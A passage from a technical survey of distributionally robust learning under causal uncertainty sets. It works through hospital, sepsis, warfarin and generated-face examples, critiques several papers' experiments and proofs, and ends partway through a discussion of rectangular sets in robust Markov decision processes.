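so D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(ν(Z)/P(Z))] = D_f(ν(Z)‖P(Z)). Now take any distribution that lies both in the joint ball and among the interventions on Z. It has the form ν(Z)P(rest | Z) because it is an intervention, and its divergence is at most ρ because it lies in the ball. The identity turns this into a bound on ν(Z), so the distribution belongs to U. Reading the same steps backwards shows that every member of U lies in both sets. A cap on the density ratio works in the same way, since the ratio itself is unchanged.

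In the age example, doubling the share of old patients gives them a weight of 2 and all other patients a weight of 0.75. Because these weights depend only on age, the χ²-divergence is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25 whether we compute it from ages alone or from complete records.

Transport balls do not have this property. An intervention that shifts Z also shifts the effects of Z, and a transport distance over all variables includes both shifts. Suppose that T = 2Z + U, where the noise U is independent of Z, and an intervention raises every Z by 1. The W₂ distance between the old and new distributions of Z is 1. Every T rises by 2, so the W₂ distance between the old and new joint distributions is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. A ball of radius 1 around P(Z) therefore contains the new distribution of Z, but a ball of radius 1 around the joint distribution P does not contain the new joint distribution.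 The joint distance is never smaller than the distance for Z alone, because any transport plan for all the variables includes a plan for Z.

A learner who wants to combine interventions with transport must therefore choose which distance to bound. Bounding the joint distance permits only small changes in causes that have strong effects, and the result depends on the units used to measure those effects. *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (2023) defines a distance that uses only plans compatible with the causal graph, and *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies such a distance to robust optimisation. The advantage of this distance is that average treatment effects change continuously with it under suitable assumptions. But it does not restore the identity, since the optimal plan in the example already respects the graph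 and the distance is still 2.24.

Singh and colleagues use "adversarial" to describe shifts within a divergence ball around the training distribution. Their set does not include norm-bounded perturbations of single inputs. The causal graph limits which reweightings of the training data the set includes, but it does not add cases missing from that data, such as patients over ninety.

### The running example under three sets

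We compare the three uncertainty sets on the two classifiers. The original errs on 50% of old patients and 10% of young ones, and the other errs on 30% of each group.

| Uncertainty set | Original, α = 0.5 | Rival, α = 0.5 | Original, α = 0.2 | Rival, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection set (age only) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Joint ball | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unbounded intervention on age | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

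The learner's choice depends on the size of the shift only with the intersection set. With the joint ball, the learner chooses the original at both values of α, because this set ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rates. With unbounded intervention, it always chooses the rival. With the intersection set, it chooses the original when α is above 0.4 and the rival when α is below 0.4. At α = 0.4, up to half of the patients may be old, and both classifiers have a robust risk of 0.30.

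At α = 0.2 the density ratio is capped at 5, which is enough to make every patient old. The intersection set therefore contains every age mix, and its robust risk equals that of unbounded intervention. The joint ball gives a robust risk of 0.90, although even unbounded changes in age cannot push the error rate above 0.50. The ball's worst-case population consists almost entirely of patients, young and old, whom the classifier misclassifies.

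The learner still has to choose α. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the largest acceptable loss and finding the smallest α at which the robust risk stays within it. If a hospital accepts an error rate of 30%, this α is 0.4 for the original classifier. A doctor can compare this number with what is known about other hospitals. To choose α directly, Li and colleagues propose using the size of a known small group. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older made up about 5% of the records, so α could be set to 0.05.

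Singh and colleagues use the letter δ for two quantities, which makes their choice of α easy to misread. In their definition of the set, δ is a radius that the logarithm of the density ratio may not exceed, so the ratio is capped at e^δ and α = e^(−δ). In their dual formula and their estimator, δ is the proportion α itself. For δ = 0.1, the first reading caps the ratio at about 1.11 and the second at 10.

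### The supervised experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the set in a simulation with one cause X_c and one effect X_e of the outcome Y. X_c clusters around −4 in a minority group and around 4 in the majority. Y is X_c²/8 plus noise that is larger in the majority, and X_e is Y²/8 plus noise. The training and test sets each had 2,000 cases. Only the minority's share of the test data varied, from 0.2 to 0.9. All methods fitted linear models without a constant term under squared loss. This class is misspecified because no line through the origin can fit a parabola.

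In a simplified case without noise or X_e, every X_c is exactly −4 or 4, so Y is about 2 in both groups. If 20% of the training cases belong to the minority, least squares gives a slope of 0.3. The squared error is then 0.64 in the majority but 10.24 in the minority, for which the line predicts −1.2. A slope of 0 gives a squared error of 4 in both groups. Least squares has the lower average squared error when the minority makes up less than 35% of the test data. When the minority makes up 90%, the average squared error of least squares is about 9.3.

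In the simulation, ordinary training on both features had the lowest error when the test data resembled the training data, but its error grew with the shift. Regression on the cause alone also got worse with the shift and had a higher error than the other methods, even though only the cause shifted. One likely reason is that it could not use X_e, which is positive on average in both groups and can therefore partly replace the missing constant term. Among the robust methods, joint DRO had the highest error, followed by RISe with shifts allowed in both features. RISe with shifts allowed only in X_c had the lowest error and did well under both small and large shifts.

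The tuning procedure considerably weakens this evidence. Singh and colleagues chose each method's settings separately for each test environment, using data from that environment. They acknowledge nobody could do this in practice and say they wanted to compare the best version of each method. But some methods had more combinations of settings to choose from than others. The search covered eight learning rates, five smoothness constants and three values of α. RISe uses all three settings, so it had 120 combinations, while ordinary training and causal regression use only the learning rate and had eight.

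The smoothness constant gives RISe a further advantage. Low values make the estimator behave much like ordinary training and high values much like joint DRO, so a search on the test data can pick whichever suits that environment. Each point on the curve for RISe may also come from a different model, so the results do not show that any single model did well across all the shifts. A fairer test would fix α and the smoothness constant before looking at any test environment. The experiment does show that a graph can help when it identifies the right variable, since RISe had the same search available for both features and did better with X_c alone.

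### When the model class contains the best predictor

Misspecification was essential to this result. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues argue that RISe and the causal solution agree if the class is correctly specified, the loss is squared error and Y has no effects among the features. They compare the smallest achievable risk under three sets. The training distribution lies in the intersection set, which in turn lies in the set of unbounded interventions, so

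ordinary risk ≤ RISe risk ≤ causal risk.

When none of the features are effects of Y, ordinary training and regression on the causes give the same predictor. Singh and colleagues conclude that the first and last risks are equal, so the middle one must equal them too.

This step fails in general because it assumes that the causal predictor's worst-case risk equals its training risk. The best prediction at x has an expected squared error equal to the variance of Y given x, and an adversary who can change the distribution of x will shift it towards the values where this variance is greatest. The two risks are therefore equal only if the noise does not vary with the inputs, but it does vary in the paper's own simulation. If the noise has a variance of 0.1 in a group that makes up 20% of cases and a variance of 2 in the rest, the best predictor has an ordinary risk of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.62.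 With α = 0.5, the adversary can choose a population that belongs entirely to the noisier group, so the RISe risk and the causal risk are both 2.

The claim about predictors still holds, with a different proof. Let f\*(x) be the mean of Y given X = x. At every x, no other prediction has a smaller expected squared error. Changing how often each x occurs does not alter this, so for every Q in the set and every other predictor f, the risk of f\* under Q is at most the risk of f under Q. Taking the supremum over Q on both sides shows that f\* has the smallest robust risk. The proof requires no assumption about the noise and works for every uncertainty set that changes only the distribution of the inputs.

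If some features are effects of Y and only Z shifts, the same proof applies to the best predictor from all the features, which ordinary training on them aims for. This predictor can differ from the regression on the causes, which protects against a larger set of distributions where the mechanisms of the effects may change too.

Although f\* is always a solution, it may not be the only one. In the example with two noise levels, a model whose predictions for the quiet group are all wrong by 1 has an expected error of 1.1 there. This is still below 2, so the worst half of the population remains in the noisy group and the robust risk does not change. RISe could return this model, but ordinary training on enough data would not. A learner who trusts the model class therefore has a reason to prefer ordinary training.

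*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for the worst-off group in a data set. Ordinary training already minimises that group's training error if group membership can be determined from the features and the model class can use a different predictor for each group. Decision trees can do this by splitting on the group first. In the running example, a combined classifier that uses the rival for old patients and the original for young ones errs on 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones. Its average training error is 14%, compared with 18% for the original and 30% for the rival, so ordinary training would choose it. It does at least as well as both at every age mix, so no uncertainty set over age would change the choice.

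## Bounded changes in how variables respond to their causes, 2020–2022

Singh and colleagues' intersection set leaves out conditional shifts, such as a change in how readily doctors order blood tests. Two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may order very different numbers of tests.

To extend the running example, suppose the training hospital tests half of the patients in each age group, and the classifier uses the result when there is one. Among old patients, it errs on 20% of those with a test and 80% of those without. Among young patients, the rates are 8% and 12%. The average error rates are still 50% for the old, 10% for the young and 18% overall. If another hospital has the same age mix but tests nobody, the error rate there is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.256.

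### Worst-case conditional subpopulations

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the user name variables Z whose distribution stays fixed and variables W whose distribution given Z may change. (In the intersection set, Z stood for the variables that shift. Here those are W.) The uncertainty set contains every distribution

Q = P(Z) · Q(W | Z) · P(rest | W, Z) with Q(W | Z)/P(W | Z) ≤ 1/α.

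If Z is empty, this is the uncertainty set used in marginal DRO. Z may also include the outcome. For example, doctors order more medical tests for sick patients, so whether a test is ordered depends on disease. If ordering habits change, so does how strongly a test order indicates disease, and P(Y | features) shifts. Marginal DRO over the features cannot represent this shift.

Let μ(W, Z) be the expected loss given W and Z. The cap applies separately at each value of Z, and the distribution of Z is fixed, so the worst case splits into one small problem per value. Each of these problems averages μ over the worst-off share α of the cases with that value. The robust risk is

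R = inf over functions η of E_P[η(Z) + (μ(W, Z) − η(Z))₊/α].

Here η(z) is the conditional quantile that μ exceeds in a share α of the cases with Z = z. Marginal DRO uses the same formula with a single number η in place of η(z).

In the running example, Z is age and W is whether the patient has a test. With α = 0.5, the worst-off half of each age group is the half without a test. The formula gives 0.8 for the old and 0.12 for the young, and the robust risk is 0.256.

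If Z contains exact ages and blood pressures, the evaluator has to estimate both μ and η with flexible regressions. These converge slowly, and inserting them into the formula can give a badly biased answer. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the data into folds, fit μ̂ and η̂ on all folds but one, and average over the remaining fold

η̂ + (μ̂ − η̂)₊/α + ĥ(ℓ − μ̂)/α,

where ĥ is 1 if μ̂ exceeds η̂ and 0 otherwise. The last term removes most of the bias. If μ̂ is too low by 0.01 for the selected cases, the middle term is too low by 0.01/α for each of them, and the last term, which uses the actual losses, makes up the difference on average. What remains comes mostly from cases on the wrong side of the quantile, and these lie close to it.

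Like the correction that Li and colleagues use for marginal shifts, this one keeps the error at order 1/√n. The estimate is approximately normal, so the evaluator can compute a confidence interval. But its variance grows like 1/α², and when α is small the regressions may smooth over rare groups with high losses and understate the risk. When W is binary, many cases share the same μ and the quantile falls on a tie. Adding random noise between 0 and ε to μ̂ breaks the ties and changes the risk by at most ε.

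### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency department encounters at one hospital, 2.1% of them with sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained a random forest on the rest. W indicated whether doctors ordered a lab test, and Z contained age, sex and sepsis status.

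The hospital ordered the test for 11% of its patients, while a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. As α falls, the worst subpopulation contains a larger share of tested patients, and at α = 0.39 that share reaches 23%. If the two hospitals differ only in their ordering habits, accuracy at the second should be no lower than the worst-case estimate for α = 0.39. Accuracy there was roughly equal to the estimate and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

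The match is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of hospitals, and choosing α = 0.39 required the second hospital's ordering rate. A developer could learn such a rate without collecting any diagnoses. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital, at 2.8% of encounters, whereas the uncertainty set holds prevalence fixed. A classifier that never predicted sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients at the first hospital and 97.2% at the second, so the difference in prevalence may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

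The worst subpopulations also show where the model fails. In them, the correlation between having sepsis and having a test ordered fell as α fell, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely than at those that test selectively. A second random forest, trained with the surgery estimator to avoid depending on ordering habits, had an advantage over the first that grew as α fell and became statistically significant at α = 0.1 and below.

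### Limits that a doctor can check

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that an uncertainty set with a moderate α can include absurd hospitals. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A hospital that tested every healthy patient and no sick patient would raise both the tested share of the healthy and the untested share of the sick from 27% to 100%, a density ratio of 1/0.27 in each case. For any α below 0.27, the set includes this hospital, which is the worst case for their classifier because the classifier has learned that a test order suggests disease.

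The running example has the same weakness, because α = 0.5 already allows a hospital that tests nobody. For marginal shifts, Li and colleagues concede that arbitrary subpopulations may be too conservative when the shifting variables have a natural geometry. For example, a worst-case subpopulation could include patients aged 70 and 72 but not those aged 71.

Thams and colleagues describe the change in a mechanism with a few parameters instead. They assume that the mechanism belongs to an exponential family,

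P(W | Z) ∝ g(W) exp(κ(Z) · T(W)),

where T is a known function of W, g is a fixed base function and κ can depend on the causes Z in any way. A shift replaces κ(Z) by κ(Z) + s(Z; δ), where the user chooses the form of s and limits the size of δ. For a binary W the assumption is no restriction at all, because κ is then just the log-odds of W = 1. For a continuous W it is a real one. The method can shift several mechanisms together, each with its own parameters.

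In the simplest case, s = δ, so the log-odds change by the same amount for every patient. At the training hospital in the running example, the odds of going without a test are 1. A shift of δ = 1 multiplies them by e, about 2.7, and raises the untested share from 50% to 73% in both age groups. The error rate at that hospital is 0.215.

Users can debate which limits to place on the parameters, and those limits affect the worst case. With no limits, the worst case in the simulated example lowers accuracy from 75% to 16%. If the change in the log-odds of being tested may differ by at most 1 between sick and healthy patients, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody, and accuracy is 50%. If the log-odds must change equally for both groups and the testing rate may fall by at most 20 percentage points, worst-case accuracy is 69%.

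Thams and colleagues imagine experts following these steps, tightening the limits until the worst case looks realistic. But tighter limits can only improve the reported accuracy, so only the experts' judgement prevents them from excluding a shift that will later occur.

### A quadratic approximation

The expected loss is linear in the probabilities Q(W | Z), but those probabilities are not linear in δ. For a binary variable, they follow an S-shaped curve. The expected loss can therefore be neither convex nor concave in δ, and with many parameters it can have many local maxima. Finding the global maximum of such a function is NP-hard in general.

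Reweighting the training data also becomes unreliable for large shifts. Thams and colleagues give an example in which the mean of a standard normal variable moves by δ and the evaluator estimates the new mean from n cases drawn before the shift. At δ = 3, the variance of the reweighted estimate is about 300,000/n, compared with about 350/n for the alternative they propose.

This alternative is a second-order Taylor expansion around the training distribution:

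E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

When s = δ, the derivative of the log-density at δ = 0 is ε = T(W) − E_P[T(W) | Z], so differentiating the reweighted loss gives g = E_P[ℓε]. If only one mechanism shifts, H is the average over Z of the covariance between ℓ and εεᵀ given Z. The evaluator can estimate g and H from training data without density ratios, by regressing the loss and T(W) on Z and multiplying the residuals.

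In the running example, g is 0.038 and H is 0, so the approximate error rate is 0.18 + 0.038δ. At δ = 1 this gives 0.218, close to the true rate of 0.215. At δ = 4 it gives 0.332, although no change in testing habits can raise the error rate above 0.256.

Thams and colleagues bound the approximation error for a single shifting variable by ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in H on the straight path from 0 to δ, where the size of a change is its largest absolute eigenvalue. At δ = 1 in our example, the bound is 0.007 and the actual error is 0.003. Computing the bound requires estimating H away from the training distribution, which is hard for the same reasons as estimating the shifted loss. The expansion is exact for mean shifts of the anchor in the linear model of anchor regression, because the squared loss there is quadratic in the shift.

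The remaining task is to maximise the quadratic over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ λ. H often has positive eigenvalues, so this problem is still non-concave, but it is a well-studied exception known as the trust-region problem. A permitted δ is optimal exactly when some ν ≥ 0 satisfies

(νI − H)δ = g,

νI − H has no negative eigenvalues, and either ν = 0 or ‖δ‖ = λ. Apart from a degenerate case that needs separate treatment, the solver only has to search for the one number ν, because the length of δ shrinks as ν grows. Specialised algorithms do this in polynomial time.

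For example, suppose the log-odds of being old shift by γ and the log-odds of going untested shift by δ, subject to γ² + δ² ≤ 1. The solution is γ ≈ 0.88 and δ ≈ 0.47, which makes 38% of patients old and leaves 62% untested. For this shift, the approximation gives an error rate of 0.279, and the true rate is 0.280. The age shift is larger because a small change in the age mix raises the error rate more than a similar change in testing.

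### A test on generated faces

The main experiment used a classifier that predicts gender from face images. Thams and colleagues trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used it to generate faces from nine binary attributes linked by a causal graph. The mechanisms of eight attributes could shift, controlled by a vector δ of 31 parameters with ‖δ‖ ≤ 2. They searched for the worst shift on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each, then generated new images to measure the true accuracy after the shift.

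Accuracy before any shift was 0.912. The shifts found with the approximation lowered it to 0.874 on average, while those found by optimising a reweighted estimate (importance sampling) lowered it only to 0.889 on average. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 for importance sampling. In the run with the median result, the largest change raised the probability that an older woman is bald from 4.7% to 10.9%.

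For larger λ the comparison is less one-sided.

| Average accuracy | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift found by the approximation: true | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.648 |
| Same shift, estimated by the approximation | 0.863 | 0.711 | 0.466 |
| Same shift, estimated by importance sampling | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.625 |
| Shift found by importance sampling: true | 0.889 | 0.746 | 0.596 |
| Same shift, estimated by importance sampling | 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.130 |

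Importance sampling greatly overestimates the damage from shifts found using importance sampling, probably because the search tends to select values of δ where the estimated damage happens to be too high. It is much more accurate for shifts found using the approximation. It therefore works best to search with the approximation and evaluate with importance sampling, although at λ = 10 the approximation no longer finds the more harmful shifts.

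Because a generator produced every image, the distribution of images given the attributes stayed fixed by design. In real photographs, that distribution may change. A related approach in medical imaging changes the images themselves. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses causal generative models to simulate how a chest X-ray or mammogram would look with a different scanner or recorded sex. For shifts chosen in advance, these images predicted real changes in performance better than simple changes in brightness or contrast did.

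### Several mechanisms at once

A new hospital may have both older patients and fewer tests. The worst case over several shifts is easy to find if each changeable mechanism has a separate budget for every combination of earlier values. List the variables with causes before effects, and let J(v₁, …, v_k) be the worst expected loss once the first k variables have these values. After the last variable, J is the loss itself. Then work backwards. At a fixed mechanism, J is the ordinary average over the next variable. At a changeable one it is

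J(v₁, …, v_(k−1)) = sup over permitted Q_k of E_(Q_k)[J(v₁, …, v_k)].

If the budget is a cap of 1/α on the density ratio, this is again the average over the worst-off fraction α. The procedure is exact because the choice after one history doesn't reduce the budget for another, and raising J after any history never lowers the total.

With α = 0.5 for both shifts in the running example, the last changeable mechanism is testing. Its worst case leaves everybody untested, with errors of 0.8 for the old and 0.12 for the young. Going back to age, the cap allows at most 40% old patients, so the robust risk is

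0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.392.

Suppose the rival classifier errs on 30% of patients, whether or not they are tested. A learner who considers only age shifts keeps the original classifier, because its worst-case error is 26%. A learner who considers only testing shifts also keeps it, because its worst-case error is 25.6%. A learner who allows both shifts together switches to the rival, because the original's worst-case error then exceeds 30%.

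The result is higher than the 0.36 of the joint ball with the same α, even though the ball permits every kind of shift, because the two caps multiply. Old patients without a test make up 10% of the training population and 40% of the worst case, a density ratio of 4.

To keep the overall shift smaller, the learner can cap the joint density ratio of age and testing at 2. This gives all old patients and some of the untested young ones more weight, and the robust risk is 0.272. Shared budgets of this kind stay convex whenever the changed mechanisms may respond to all earlier variables. Keeping the other mechanisms fixed then imposes only linear constraints on Q, and the intersection with an f-divergence ball is a convex set. (Research on sequential decisions calls sets with separate budgets "rectangular".)

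Convexity can fail when one parameter governs several situations, as δ does in the parametric sets, or when a mechanism has to ignore an earlier variable. Suppose a hospital orders two tests independently, each for half of its patients, and a classifier errs whenever exactly one of the two results is available. With ordering rates a and b, the error rate is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

If the rates a and b can each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the worst-case error rate is 0.68, at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 or the reverse. At the training rates, halfway between these two peaks, the error rate is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The two peaks remain if the separate ranges are replaced with a shared limit on the total change in a and b.

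The backward procedure gives 0.80 for this example because it lets the rate for the second test depend on whether the doctor ordered the first. This is correct if doctors may start to treat the tests as substitutes. If they keep ordering them independently, 0.80 is only an upper bound.

### Guaranteed bounds for discrete models

In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) study the case in which all variables are discrete and the graph limits what each mechanism can respond to. Their interventional robustness problem is to find the highest probability of some event, such as a false negative, when the mechanisms of chosen variables can change in any way. Because no budget limits these changes, the uncertainty set resembles the unbounded interventions underlying causal prediction.

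The problem is hard even without a budget. The probability of the event is linear in each row of a mechanism's probability table, so some worst case puts all the probability in each row on a single value. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem of choosing these values and MAP inference, the problem of finding the most probable values of some variables after averaging over others, can each be converted into the other with only polynomial growth in size. MAP inference is NP-hard, so their problem is too.

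They therefore compute bounds, first compiling the causal model and the classifier into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that outputs the probability of the event. Each addition sums over the values of one variable. To get an upper bound, they replace the additions for the changeable variables with maxima and the entries of those variables' probability tables with 1. This works only if the circuit handles causes before their effects. As in the similar backward procedure, the bound can be too high because the circuit may use different values for the same table row after different histories.

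They compute a lower bound by improving one row at a time until no single change helps. Every step is a real intervention, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the one this finds.

In tests on three standard networks, the two bounds were often identical. The widest gap in the main results was between 0.3275 and 0.3433, for a car insurance model in which six variables could change and about 10^36 interventions were possible. Compilation is the slowest step, since its worst-case time grows exponentially with how interconnected the variables are. It took between half a second and 77 seconds for these networks. Computing a bound then took at most a few seconds, and the same circuit works for many different sets of changeable variables.

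The insurance model also shows how such bounds can explain a classifier's failures. A simple classifier predicts from age, driving history and car model whether a claim will have high medical costs. High costs occur in 7.2% of cases, and the classifier misses them in 2.5% of all cases. If customers can alter their driving history, the bound on missed cases rises to the full 7.2%, because the classifier predicts low costs for every customer whose driving history is "none". If customers can change the cushioning inside the car, the bound is 6.1%, because less cushioning makes expensive injuries more common without changing the classifier's inputs.

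### From evaluating a model to training one

The methods based on conditional subpopulations, parametric sets and circuit bounds only evaluate models that have already been trained. Thams and colleagues suggest that minimising their quadratic approximation over models could extend anchor regression to nonlinear models, but they leave open whether this minimisation is tractable.

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, argue that the approximation does not extend to choosing treatments, because it would have to enumerate all treatments for every combination of the causes' values. They instead put intervals around the coefficients and noise of additive causal equations, and use standard optimisation software to evaluate and learn treatment policies.

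Training is simpler if the shift affects the outcome directly, as the new strain of disease did in the running example. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, keep the density ratio of Y given X between α and 1/α and place almost no limit on the distribution of X. They minimise

E_P[αℓ + (1 − α)η(X) + (1/α − α)(ℓ − η(X))₊]

over the predictor and the function η together. Without the lower limit on the ratio, this would be the dual formula for conditional subpopulations, with X fixed and Y changeable. The objective is convex if the loss is convex in the prediction, and in practice they train one neural network for the predictions and another for η. The best predictions don't depend on the future distribution of X, because a flexible model can solve the worst-case problem separately at each x. A restricted model class has to compromise between values of x, and then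 the learner needs weights that reflect how common each value will be.

An example from Sahoo and colleagues shows how the conditional method differs from joint DRO. X is 1 in three quarters of cases and 0 in the rest. Y is 4 or −4 when X = 0 and 10 or −10 when X = 1, with the positive value twice as likely in training. Under squared loss, ordinary training predicts 1.33 at X = 0 and 3.33 at X = 1. The positive values may be common only because of how the data were collected, so a robust method should move both predictions towards zero. The conditional method predicts 0.67 and 1.67 at α = 0.8, and 0 for both at α = 2/3.

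Joint DRO with the same limits on the ratio leaves the prediction at X = 0 unchanged for every α. It changes the prediction at X = 1, where the errors are larger, and at α = 2/3 it predicts 1.00 there, less than the 1.33 at X = 0. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the methods on two prediction tasks. One used data on intensive-care stays with artificial shifts. The other used mental-health scores from an online survey with a low response rate and a more representative telephone survey. In both tasks, the conditional method gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the training distribution and on the shifted one.

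## Robust evaluation of policies, 2020–2026

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of a new policy from data on an old one. A policy gives the probability of each treatment T for a patient with context Z, such as age. For example, a hospital may want to know how patients will fare under a new rule for prescribing a drug, but its records show each patient's outcome only under the treatment that the patient received. If the new policy will run at another hospital, the environment also changes. The evaluator knows the change of policy exactly and can correct for it by weighting the data, but needs an uncertainty set for the unknown change of environment.

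### Joint balls for bandits

Write π(T | Z) for the new policy and P(T | Z) for the old one, and give each record the importance weight

W = π(T | Z)/P(T | Z).

The weighted average E_P[WY] then equals the average outcome under the new policy at the same hospital. This holds only if the old policy had some chance of giving each treatment that the new one would give, and no hidden variable affected both treatment and outcome.

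Suppose a coin toss decided whether each patient at the training hospital got the drug, and the new policy gives it only to old patients. Records in which the treatment matches the new policy get a weight of 2, and the rest get 0. If 20% of patients are old, half of the old patients recover with the drug, and 90% of the young recover without it, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Because Y is now a benefit, the worst case is the smallest expected outcome over the uncertainty set. We call this smallest expected outcome the robust value.

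Researchers call a problem with one decision per patient a contextual bandit. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, put a KL ball of radius ρ around the joint distribution of contexts and outcomes. The robust value is

sup over λ > 0 of −λ log E_P[W exp(−Y/λ)] − λρ,

so the search over distributions again reduces to a search over one number, which Newton's method solves quickly. They also learn policies this way. The regret, meaning the gap in robust value between the learned policy and the best one in the class, shrinks like n^(−1/2), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

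They suggest two ways to choose the radius ρ. With data from several cities, the learner can measure how far apart the cities' data distributions are. Otherwise, the learner can decide how much value to give up for robustness and choose the largest radius that stays within that limit.

When outcomes are binary, the joint ball ranks policies by their ordinary success rates as long as the robust values stay above 0, the same weakness it has in classification. Mu, Chandak and colleagues saw this in experiments with binary rewards in *Factored DRO* (2022). They note that Blanchet and colleagues got good results on voting data, which also have binary outcomes, after shifting the rewards by a different amount for each action.

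### When only the context shifts

For bandits, Singh and colleagues use an intersection set in which only the distribution of the context may change:

U = {Q ≪ P : Q = ν(Z) · π(T | Z) · P(Y | Z, T) and D(ν(Z)‖P(Z)) ≤ ρ}.

The importance weights take care of π. Let m(Z) = E_P[WY | Z], the expected outcome under the new policy for each context. If D caps the density ratio at 1/α, the robust value is

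sup over η of η − E_P[(η − m(Z))₊]/α,

which is the average of m over the share α of patients for whom the policy does worst. In the example with α = 0.5, the best η is 0.9, and the formula gives 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.74. This is the recovery rate at a hospital where 40% of patients are old. Singh and colleagues print a different formula, the infimum of η + E_P[(m(Z) − η)₊]/α. That is the average over the best-off share, 0.90 in the example, and would be the worst case only if Y were a harm.

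Their synthetic study has 2,000 training records, a binary treatment and two context features. One feature clusters around 10 in one group and −10 in the other, and only the sizes of the two groups change in the test data. With α = 0.8, they measured each method's error as the squared difference between its estimate and the policy's true value. An estimate that ignored the shift did well when the test data resembled the training data. RISe did better under moderate shifts, and the joint ball had the lowest error under large ones.

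The hospital example shows how a joint ball can have a lower squared error than RISe. With α = 0.8, at most 25% of patients can be old, so RISe gives 0.80, while a joint cap on the density ratio gives 1 − 0.18/0.8 = 0.775. At a hospital where 60% of patients are old, the true recovery rate is 0.66. That hospital lies outside both sets, and the joint estimate is closer only because it is lower. Squared error is also an odd measure for a worst-case value, which should lie below the true value for most hospitals in the set, and it mostly reflects how well α = 0.8 happens to match each shift.

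The second study used records of 5,528 patients who took warfarin. Each patient's correct dose is known, so the policy's true accuracy can be computed. Singh and colleagues fitted a dosing policy by linear regression on held-out data, with a reward of 1 for the right dose and 0 otherwise. They then raised the share of test patients whose race was unknown by removing more and more patients with a recorded race. The policy did worse on patients whose race was unknown. RISe, again with α = 0.8, had a lower error than both the joint ball and importance weighting alone.

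The joint ball's mean squared error was around 0.7, more than its uncertainty set can explain. With binary rewards, a cap of 1.25 raises the failure rate by at most a quarter, so it lowers the robust value by at most 0.25, or about 0.06 when squared. One possible cause is the importance weights. If the worst case is taken over the products WY instead of the outcomes, every record with weight 0 looks like a failed treatment. In the coin-toss example, 59% of the products are 0, so with α = 0.5 the joint estimate would be 0 instead of 0.64. The warfarin result is therefore weaker evidence for the smaller set than the gap suggests.

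### Sequences of decisions

Doctors often treat a patient repeatedly, and each treatment affects the patient's later condition. A Markov decision process models this with states s, actions a, rewards r(s, a) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards from state s onwards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1.

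Now let the transition probabilities for each pair of state and action vary within their own uncertainty set U(s, a). For a policy that takes action π(s) in state s, the robust value solves the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · inf over P in U(s, π(s)) of E_P[V(s′)].

The evaluator solves the equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ. This extends the previous section's backward procedure for several mechanisms to an unlimited number of steps.

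Each pass solves one small DRO problem per state, so any set with a tractable worst case will do. Singh and colleagues split the next state into a part s′₁ whose mechanism may shift and a part s′₂ whose mechanism stays fixed:

P(s′ | s, a) = ν(s′₁ | s, a) · P₀(s′₂ | s, a, s′₁), with D(ν(s′₁ | s, a)‖P₀(s′₁ | s, a)) ≤ ρ.

Here P₀ is the training environment. The evaluator averages V over s′₂ and then finds the worst case over s′₁, as in the bandit problem.

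### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation requires that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other, a condition called (s, a)-rectangularity. This condition makes evaluation tractable, but it can add environments to the uncertainty set that could never exist.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example in which a single unknown number determines which of two actions leads to the good state. In a medical version, an infection has two strains, and each responds to only one of two drugs. A doctor who does not know the local strain can cure half of the patients at any hospital by tossing a coin to choose each patient's drug. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose the response to each drug separately. The set therefore includes a hospital where neither drug works, which gives every policy a robust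 value of 0.

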